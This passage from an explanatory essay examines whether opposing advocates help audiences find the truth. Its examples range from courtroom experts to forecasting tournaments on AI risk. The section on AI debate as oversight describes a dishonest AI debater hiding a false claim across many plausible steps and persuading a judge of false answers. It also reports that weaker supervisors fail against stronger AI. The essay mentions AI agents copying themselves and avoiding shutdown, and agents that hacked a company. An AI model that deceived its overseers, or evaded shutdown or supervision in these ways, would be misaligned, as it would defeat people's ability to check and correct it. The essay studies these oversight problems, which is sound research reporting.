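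But the students could partly check the reasoning. *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) breaks down the results of the same experiments by the students' mathematical skill and the difficulty of the problem. When the experts only stated answers, students with above-median test scores earned 19 cents a problem and the others earned 7 cents. When the experts exchanged reasons, this gap closed, but the gap between easy and difficult problems did not. A problem counted as difficult if fewer than half of the students working alone solved it. So reasons can help an unskilled audience, but they help less on difficult questions, where the audience most needs help.

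### Experts who know which side hired them

In the mathematics experiment, the experts knew the truth and chose whether to tell it. Experts in real disputes may come to see the evidence differently because of the side they are on. The psychologist Daniel Murrie and his colleagues tested this in 2013 with forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. UVA Health's *Bias in the courtroom* explains that 118 of them attended two days of real training in return for agreeing to do paid work for a state agency that was supposedly reviewing many sexually violent offenders. After each expert met a real lawyer, half believed they were working for the prosecution and half for the defence.

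Murrie's team then gave all of them the same four files. The 108 experts who scored them used two standard risk scales. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give the offenders higher scores, by up to 0.85 of a standard deviation on the scale that left more room for judgement. The difference was smaller on the other scale, which relies more on facts such as the number of past convictions. The files have no agreed correct score, but two randomly chosen groups should give the same file roughly the same average.

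Murrie told Medical Xpress (2013) that most people in his field try to be objective and take pride in it. His experiment may understate the problem, because the researchers assigned the experts to sides at random. A lawyer choosing a witness can also look for one who already favors the client's side.

Spamann (2024) found that law students assigned a side in an oral argument made predictions biased towards that side. Reminding them to step back and answer as a neutral observer had no detectable effect. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) argues more broadly that playing a partisan role skews how people interpret evidence, what they believe and how they judge a case.

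Mill wanted advocates to be sincere, but these findings weaken sincerity as a reason for trusting them. If someone can acquire a sincere belief by being assigned to a side, sincerity is weak evidence that the belief is true. The findings also imply that researchers who score transcripts of an AI agent's behaviour should not know whether an AI company or a worried donor is paying for the work. Concealing this would be easy and would remove the cue that biased Murrie's experts.

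### What jurors learn from an opposing expert

American courts count on opposing experts to expose bad science. This works only if their testimony lowers jurors' opinion of a flawed study more than of a sound one. The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera and her colleagues have tested this with mock jurors. In *Expert Evidence*, she reports that opposing experts do identify the flaws in a study when asked to testify against it. Jurors who hear them become more doubtful of expert evidence in general but no better at telling good methods from bad. They tend to think the experts say what they are paid to say, and to take the disagreement as a sign that scientists have no consensus.

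In one of these experiments, mock jurors read a trial transcript and convicted more often when an opposing expert testified. It made no difference whether that expert addressed the flaws in the original testimony.

In an invented example, a sound study has a likelihood ratio of 6 and a flawed one has a ratio of 1.5. A discerning reader who starts at 10% would move to 40% after the sound study and 14% after the flawed one. A reader who starts at the same point but distrusts all experts might treat both studies as having a ratio of 2, and would end at 18% after either. General doubt has made this reader more cautious, but has also discarded most of the information in the sound study.

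In a 1999 experiment that Kovera cites, cross-examination didn't make jurors more sensitive to flawed methods either. Fluet and Lanzi doubted its value for theoretical reasons, but the problem in the experiment is simpler, because jurors may not recognise a good criticism when they hear one.

Boudreau and McCubbins's students did learn from opposed experts, probably because they could follow a step in a school mathematics problem, whereas jurors can't easily check whether a study needed a control group. Much of the technical argument about AI is more like the control-group question. A reader who hears one researcher defend a safety test and another attack it may conclude only that nobody knows anything.

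### Debate as a way to supervise AI

Some AI researchers want to use adversarial advocacy to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed that two AI systems should argue for different answers in front of a human judge. Each system would be rewarded for winning. They hoped that telling the truth would be the best strategy because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

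The argument depends on letting the honest debater choose which step the judge checks. Suppose a false conclusion rests on 1,000 steps, arranged as ten parts with ten sections each and ten steps in each section. The honest debater points to the faulty part, then the faulty section, then the faulty step, so the judge has to check only that step. The liar must be ready to defend all 1,000, because the honest debater could challenge any of them.

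Irving and his coauthors put this in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who reads a single argument can settle questions whose answers have short, checkable proofs, a class called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could in principle settle every question in PSPACE, a class that includes NP and is believed to be much larger. One problem in PSPACE is working out who would win certain complicated board games if both sides played perfectly.

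They also ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. Two AI players saw the whole picture and argued for different digits by taking turns revealing pixels to a simple program acting as judge. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six randomly chosen pixels, and 88.9% of the time when the players chose the six. The pixels were verifiable evidence, since neither player could fake one.

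### Debates about a text the judge can't read

Later researchers tried debates in ordinary language, usually about long stories. The debaters had read the story, while the judge had to answer a multiple-choice question without reading it in full. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and her colleagues reported that people who read one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer did no better than people who read neither. Adding a round of rebuttals didn't help. Short extracts from the story, chosen by someone who had read it, did improve accuracy.

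Julian Michael and his colleagues had more success in 2023 with human debaters who could quote from the story and respond to each other over several rounds. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. The debates were also about a third shorter than the consultancies.

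In 2024, Akbir Khan and his colleagues replaced the human debaters with AI systems.

| Judge | Accuracy with no advocate | Accuracy after an AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| A weaker AI system | 48% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 88% |

A single AI advocate helped judges less than two did. Khan's team found that judges became more accurate when the debaters became more persuasive. Michael's team had noticed a similar pattern when comparing AI debaters with more skilled human ones. Greater skill made debates more informative but consultancies more misleading. This fits the earlier distinction between eloquence and unequal eloquence. If both sides improve together, the one with the better material can make more use of it, but a judge who hears only one side doesn't have that protection.

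Zachary Kenton and his colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a wider range of tasks in the same year, including mathematics, coding and logic. AI judges did better after a debate than after hearing one advocate who had been assigned an answer at random. When the debaters had a text that the judges couldn't see, the judges also did better with a debate than with no advocate. On the other tasks, the results of that comparison were mixed. Stronger debaters raised the judges' accuracy, but by less than earlier experiments had suggested.

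The comparison with a single advocate is therefore the easier test for debate to pass. It shows that someone who has read only the doom case would probably gain from reading the skeptic case too, but not that a reader who can study the evidence directly would do better to read both cases instead.

### Confident debaters and contested claims

In 2025, Pradyumna Shyama Prasad and Minh Nhat Nguyen staged 60 debates between AI models and asked each model to estimate its chance of winning. The average estimate was about 73% before the debates began and 83% by the final round, although the average chance has to be 50% when one side wins and the other loses. In more than three fifths of the debates, both models put their own chances at 75% or higher. An opponent's arguments evidently did little to reduce a model's confidence, so a judge would learn almost nothing from how sure a debater seemed.

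Mahak Agarwal and Divyam Khanna had one copy of a model give a true answer to a question about a common misconception, while a second copy forcefully defended a false answer and a third acted as judge. Even fairly small models could talk the judge out of the true answer, and the judge was often highly confident in the false one. The debaters had only one turn, so the truthful one had no chance to reply.

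The judge may also be too weak relative to the debaters. Joshua Engels and his colleagues estimated how often a weaker AI system could successfully supervise a stronger one in four games, using Elo ratings to measure the gap in skill. At a gap of 400 points, which in chess means the stronger player should score about 91%, supervision succeeded about 52% of the time in the debate game and 14% of the time or less in the other three.

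Of these experiments, the closest to the AI risk dispute used claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Salman Rahman and his colleagues recruited people with mainstream or skeptical beliefs about these subjects and asked them to judge whether claims were true. Some discussed each claim with two AI systems arguing opposite sides, and others with a single AI adviser. Judgements were between 4 and 10 points more accurate with debate than with a single adviser.

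Debate helped people with mainstream beliefs most, by up to 15 points on the COVID-19 claims. Skeptical participants who had started out wrong also moved towards the right answer, but accuracy improved by only about 5 points. Debate can therefore make both groups more accurate without bringing them much closer together. The result is still encouraging, because participants had strong opinions on a politically divided subject, and hearing both sides didn't simply harden those opinions.

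These debaters were all much weaker than the AI systems available at the end of 2026, so the exact percentages will be out of date. A more capable debater should be better at finding flaws in false arguments, but also better at making false arguments whose flaws are hard to find.

### Arguments too long to check

The second possibility is the main theoretical objection to debate. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described the "obfuscated arguments problem" after watching people debate difficult questions in earlier experiments. A dishonest debater breaks a false claim into many plausible steps. At least one step must be wrong, but neither the honest debater nor the judge can tell which, and the dishonest debater may not know either.

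Suppose such an argument has 100 steps that all look equally sound, but exactly one is wrong. An honest debater who challenges one step at random has a 1% chance of finding the error. The debater could tell the judge there is a mistake somewhere, but a liar could make the same complaint about a sound argument of the same length. The judge can't distinguish the two cases, so lying is no longer harder than refuting a lie.

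Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras offered a partial answer in 2025, called prover-estimator debate. One debater, the prover, breaks the claim into steps. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each step and doesn't have to say which one is wrong. The prover must then pick a step and argue that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. If the prover doesn't know where the error is either, 99% for every step is a fair estimate, and the prover can't gain by attacking it. But if 100 independent steps each have a 99% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is only about 37%, so the judge can reject the conclusion even though no one has found the mistake.

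They proved that an honest debater can win under this procedure with about as much computation as its opponent, provided the argument is stable, which roughly means that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. The 100-step argument isn't stable. If the true probability of each step were 99.9% instead of 99%, the chance that all of them hold would be about 90%, and no human judge could reliably tell 99% from 99.9%.

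The two sides also disagree about whether the case for an AI catastrophe is stable in this sense. Critics often present it as a series of steps that must all be true. Soares, in his chess comparison, presents it as a conclusion that many different routes lead to, so that no single step matters much. If he is right, the argument meets the condition better than his critics suppose, though the judge would still need a sensible estimate of whether the comparison holds.

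### A text to quote and a settled answer

In the story experiments, the decisive evidence was always in a text that both debaters had read. If one misrepresented the plot, the other could quote the sentence that proved it. In Khan's debates, software marked which quotations appeared in the story, so the judge could rely on them without trusting either debater. Parrish found that extracts helped when arguments didn't, which suggests that much of the benefit may come from the text.

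For some questions about AI, debaters could quote from a text that contains the answer. If OpenAI published the full logs of the agents that hacked Hugging Face, Soares and LeCun could quote from them, and a judge could decide whether the agents had followed their instructions. In a debate about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, each side can cite papers, incidents and the other side's past mistakes, but neither has a text that shows what a superintelligence would do.

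The experimenters also knew the right answers. Michael's team could report that debate beat consultancy only because somebody had already read the stories and written down the correct choices. Anyone who stages a debate about AI risk has no such answer key, so even if the debate is well designed, they can measure how far the audience's opinions moved but not whether they moved towards the truth.

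## AI risk disputes put to structured opposition

People who stage a contest over AI risk can observe whether the two sides move closer together, but convergence doesn't prove accuracy. One camp might start at 25% and the other at 0.1%, and both might finish at 10%. If the right answer was 25%, the contest made the first camp's forecast worse.

Since 2022, researchers and debate organisers have tried several ways of getting the two camps to confront each other. They mostly measured whether the camps' views converged or what audiences thought. Some of the shorter-range forecasts have since resolved, which provides a limited check on who was right about what.

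### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

From June to October 2022, the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods.

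Participants first made forecasts alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the organisers gave prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. An advocate was therefore supposed to benefit only from persuasion that improved accuracy. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize, so for questions beyond 2030, participants also had to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Under this method, called reciprocal scoring, those who predicted best got the highest scores.

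The table gives the median forecasts. "Catastrophe" means that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" includes any outcome with fewer than 5,000 survivors.

| Event and forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
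| AI extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts put the odds of extinction by 2100 about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recall in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that neither group persuaded the other much, although the two had worked together and had money at stake.

The teams argued mainly over whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have a workable way to kill everyone. On the second point, the skeptical forecasters pointed out that millions of people live in remote places, and argued that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to reach them. The worried forecasters listed engineered diseases, nuclear weapons, nanobots and attacks on supply chains, and argued that an AI might need to succeed only once. They thus gave the kind of detailed explanation that Marcus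 had complained was missing, but the two groups still disagreed.

Agreeing on when advanced AI will arrive wouldn't have closed the gap between the superforecasters and the experts either. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace all human labour, would exist by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. The survey defined extinction a little differently from the tournament, so the comparison is rough.

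The two groups agreed much more on what to do. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the dangers. They differed only when asked to allocate $50 billion from scratch, where the superforecasters put nuclear risk ahead of AI after the tournament.

Reciprocal scoring seemed to favour the skeptics. The best scorers in both groups gave lower estimates than their colleagues, and the top fifth of the AI experts, only five people, gave a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100. But Hadshar points out that the superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting what other superforecasters would say. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other, so the scores may measure familiarity with the group's opinions more than insight into AI.

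### Eight weeks on AI alone

In July 2023, Alexander suggested that many of the tournament's participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions was not enough to absorb them. The institute had already run a study relevant to this explanation in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which opponents agree in advance on what would count as evidence for each side.

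The organisers recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" experts, choosing people who disagreed strongly. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement suggested the concerned participants. (Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and many of them worry about AI.) For eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

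| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. The ratio of the concerned group's odds to the skeptics' odds fell from 333 to 208, so a typical skeptic would still have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208 to agree with a typical member of the concerned group.

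Even this small convergence was partly a response to outside events, and the skeptics' arguments may have had little to do with it. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention that politicians and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked the participants to look for cruxes, questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer could be expected to reduce the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 1.2 points, or 5%.

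An invented example helps explain why cruxes close so little of the gap. Suppose the concerned side gives such a finding a 60% chance. They would put the risk of catastrophe at 31% if the finding came and 16% if it didn't, which averages to their current 25%. The skeptics give the finding a 20% chance and would put the risk at 3% if it came and 0.5% if it didn't, which averages to their current 1%. An onlooker who gives the finding a 40% chance would expect the two sides to end at 22% and 1.5% on average, so the gap would shrink from 24 points to 20.5.

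The expected gap shrinks only because the two sides expected different results. If both had given a positive finding a 40% chance, they would have started 20.5 points apart. A positive finding would have widened the gap to 28 points and a negative one would have narrowed it to 15.5, so the expected gap would have stayed at 20.5. Events before 2030 can therefore be expected to bring the camps together only where the camps make different predictions about them.

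The groups also differed on which questions mattered most. The concerned participants' best cruxes were about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. The skeptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Resolving one side's main uncertainty would therefore often not change the other side's views. The near-term economic effects of AI and its progress in many specific abilities were weak cruxes, although both feature heavily in public argument.

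The two sides agreed much more about the long run. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause at least one of several terrible outcomes in the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human well-being. The ratio of the two sides' odds is about 1.6 here, compared with 208 for a catastrophe by 2100. Part of the difference between these ratios comes from the broader range of outcomes in the long-run question, but the groups also have very different timetables. The median year in which participants expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics.

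Some of the skeptics disliked the label, and one wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk". By the earlier formula for restricting a dangerous technology, someone who puts the risk at 20% should support restrictions if a catastrophe would be more than 4 times as bad as an unnecessary restriction. For someone who puts it at 0.12%, the catastrophe would have to be about 830 times as bad. Many people would say extinction exceeds both thresholds, so the two groups could favour the same law while disagreeing about the danger.

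### Which forecasts came true

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. Four of them were about AI progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
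| Score reached on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the superforecasters were further off. Each of the four results alone favours the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of 2 to 4. The combined factor is probably much closer to that range than to about 65, the product of the four likelihood ratios, because the results are not independent. All four largely reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than almost anyone expected.

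Experts also expected more change than superforecasters in climate technology, which made their forecasts there less accurate. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasters beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend.

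More recent evidence on AI supports the same conclusion. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026. However, most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

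Experts and superforecasters have moved closer together on AI progress since 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys both groups regularly in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In one question, panelists rate how important AI will be in 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is comparable to credit cards and level 8 to electricity. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers from summer 2025 with the same people's answers from spring 2026. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. Superforecasters now give a slightly earlier median date for AGI than experts do, 2047 against 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The panel is a survey, so events probably did more than any exchange of arguments to bring the groups together.

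People who agree about how fast AI will progress may still disagree about the risk of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe (again, the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity) by 2100 if progress up to 2030 was slow, and 10% if it was rapid. If a reader accepts both figures and raises their probability of rapid progress from 20% to 60%, with slow progress the only alternative, their estimate of catastrophe rises only from 3.6% to 6.8%.

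*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the experts' overall estimate for 2100 was 5%. That is less than half the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament, even though AI has advanced faster than those experts expected. The drop doesn't show that anyone became less worried, because the two panels consist of different people and the 2022 experts included many effective altruists. The comparison shows how much an "expert median" can depend on who recruits the experts.

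Foreseeing rapid progress is a reason to trust someone about how capable AI will be. But the case for catastrophe also depends on what goals AI systems acquire, whether people can control them and how well governments respond, which none of the four questions tested. Even assuming AGI would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 1%, lower than the 2% that experts gave without that assumption. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-range accuracy and their views on long-term risks.

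The same caution applies to AI forecasters. In July 2026, an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. That September, four leading models gave a median estimate of 12.3% for the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100. A reader can reasonably count this as another informed opinion, but the models' track record comes from questions whose answers could later be checked.

### A public debate and its votes

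On June 22, 2023, the Canadian organisation Munk Debates held a debate before an audience on whether "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, against Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Each speaker gave a six-minute opening statement and a short rebuttal, followed by about 40 minutes of discussion and closing statements.

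Before Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), 67% of the audience supported the motion, and 92% said they might change their minds. The organisers declared LeCun and Mitchell the winners, with an official swing of 3 points in their favour. About 64% of voters must still have agreed with Bengio and Tegmark.

The fall in support for the motion from 67% to 64% is very weak evidence of persuasion. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a blog post by someone on their side of the question, explains that the voting system broke down at the end and the organisers collected the final votes by email. If 60% of the motion's opponents answered the email but only 52.5% of its supporters did, support would have appeared to fall by that much even if nobody had changed their mind. A different result, 61% to 39%, also appeared on the screen during the event, but it's unclear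 what it measured.

Munk Debates (2023) introduced a news article about the event by saying that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but 3 points was the net swing. The swing would have been the same if 36% of the audience had switched from supporting the motion to opposing it and 33% had switched the other way, so anywhere from 3% to 69% of the audience could have changed their opinions.

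Judging a debate by the swing also favours whichever side starts behind. If the arguments only confused people, and 9% of each side switched at random, about 6% of the audience would leave the larger side and 3% would leave the smaller one, which matches the observed swing. One reader of the blog post similarly suggested that hearing two intelligent pairs disagree pushes people without strong opinions towards 50-50.

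Even a perfect count would have been hard to interpret, because the motion doesn't include a probability. A voter could support it whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%. The speakers also didn't explain what they meant by an existential threat until after the first vote.

A deliberative poll fixes some of these faults. The political scientist James Fishkin developed this format, in which a random sample of people answer a survey, read a balanced briefing, discuss it in small groups, question experts who disagree and then answer the survey again. Organisers often also survey a control group that doesn't take part, to help separate the effects of the discussion from those of the news. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University held a deliberative poll on AI chatbots with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Afterwards, most participants accepted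 chatbots that behave like humans as long as users are told. This is a judgement about what people find acceptable, so it has no right answer. A question about p(doom) does have one, but the organisers of a poll on it couldn't tell whether participants had moved towards the right answer, because they wouldn't know it themselves.

### A search for disagreement that failed

In April 2025, two groups published influential and opposed accounts of the future of AI. *AI 2027* describes AI systems that automate AI research and quickly become superintelligent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change the world gradually. The two sides argued in public for months. The *AI 2027* side replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that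 people can control it safely without solving alignment.

That July, members of both groups spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then helped them write a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025. It lists 11 points of agreement, including that alignment is unsolved, that current AI shouldn't have autonomous control of critical systems, that independent auditors should examine the most advanced models, and that improving AI rapidly in secret would be dangerous.

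The two groups say they still "wildly" disagree about the long run. The three *AI 2027* authors who signed gave median dates between 2030 and 2035 for "strong AGI", meaning AI at least as good as people at virtually everything people can do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. The statement mostly records agreement that already existed but that the public argument had hidden, and it doesn't describe either side giving up a position after hearing the other's arguments.

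The two groups expect much the same things to happen in the next few years, so those years are unlikely to settle their dispute, for the reason given in the METR example. This also helps explain why the gap persists.

One of their shared forecasts already looks doubtful, more than two years before its date. They all expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, although *AI 2027* barely agreed. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. People still chose many of the problems, so a defender of the forecast could argue that AI was not working independently.

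In Boudreau and McCubbins's experiment, students could safely trust opposing experts who agreed, because both experts had seen the answer. Neither side in the common-ground statement had seen the answer. Opponents who rely on the same recent trends can both be wrong, so their agreement is better evidence about current AI systems, which both sides can examine, than about the systems of 2029.

### Why the camps stayed apart

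Lack of time may explain why disagreement persisted in the tournament. Superforecasters and experts exchanged arguments only after months of work, and some participants later said their effort had flagged by then. Lack of time explains the disagreement in the adversarial collaboration much less well, because the skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on a single subject. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding can't account for most of the 208-fold difference in odds, though longer discussion might still help.

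Perhaps people who understood each other hardly changed their minds because they already knew the arguments. Even a perfectly fair listener should be unmoved by an argument they have already weighed. This explanation fits the concerned participants, who were all experts. It is less convincing for the Munk audience, since 92% said they were open to persuasion and many were probably hearing the detailed arguments for the first time.

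The participants in the collaboration discussed their estimates for weeks and remained far apart, so they must have started from different prior probabilities or doubted each other's reasoning. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational people who start from the same prior must reach the same estimate once their estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on.

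The changes in their odds suggest that the two groups also weighed the evidence differently. If both had learned the same things and given them the same weight, their odds would have changed by the same factor. Instead, the skeptics' odds rose by a fifth while the concerned group's fell by a quarter. This is only a hint, because each group had just 11 people and three of the concerned participants cited outside events.

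The best-supported explanation is a difference in worldview, the broad assumptions that shape people's starting views and how they weigh arguments. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. It also trusted multi-step theoretical arguments more, while the skeptics wanted demonstrations. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, the two sides also disagreed about how well humanity can coordinate and regulate AI, and the skeptics thought the world more resilient.

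If worldviews explain the gap, similar gaps should appear on subjects unrelated to AI, and there is some sign that they do. In the 2022 tournament, nuclear experts gave extinction from nuclear war by 2100 a 0.55% chance, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. That is close to the eightfold difference over AI. People who study a danger for a living may know more about it, or may have chosen their field because they already feared it, and the figures are consistent with both explanations.

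Worldviews are also hard to argue about one claim at a time. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they think a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027* is hard to find. They also observe that people committed to one worldview have trouble understanding another.

People's views on AI risk may depend on loyalty as well as logic. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is a sensible one, that people whose judgement you trust have probably learned something important if they change their minds. But when everyone looks to trusted colleagues for guidance, a good argument from the other group may have little effect until someone on their own side accepts it.
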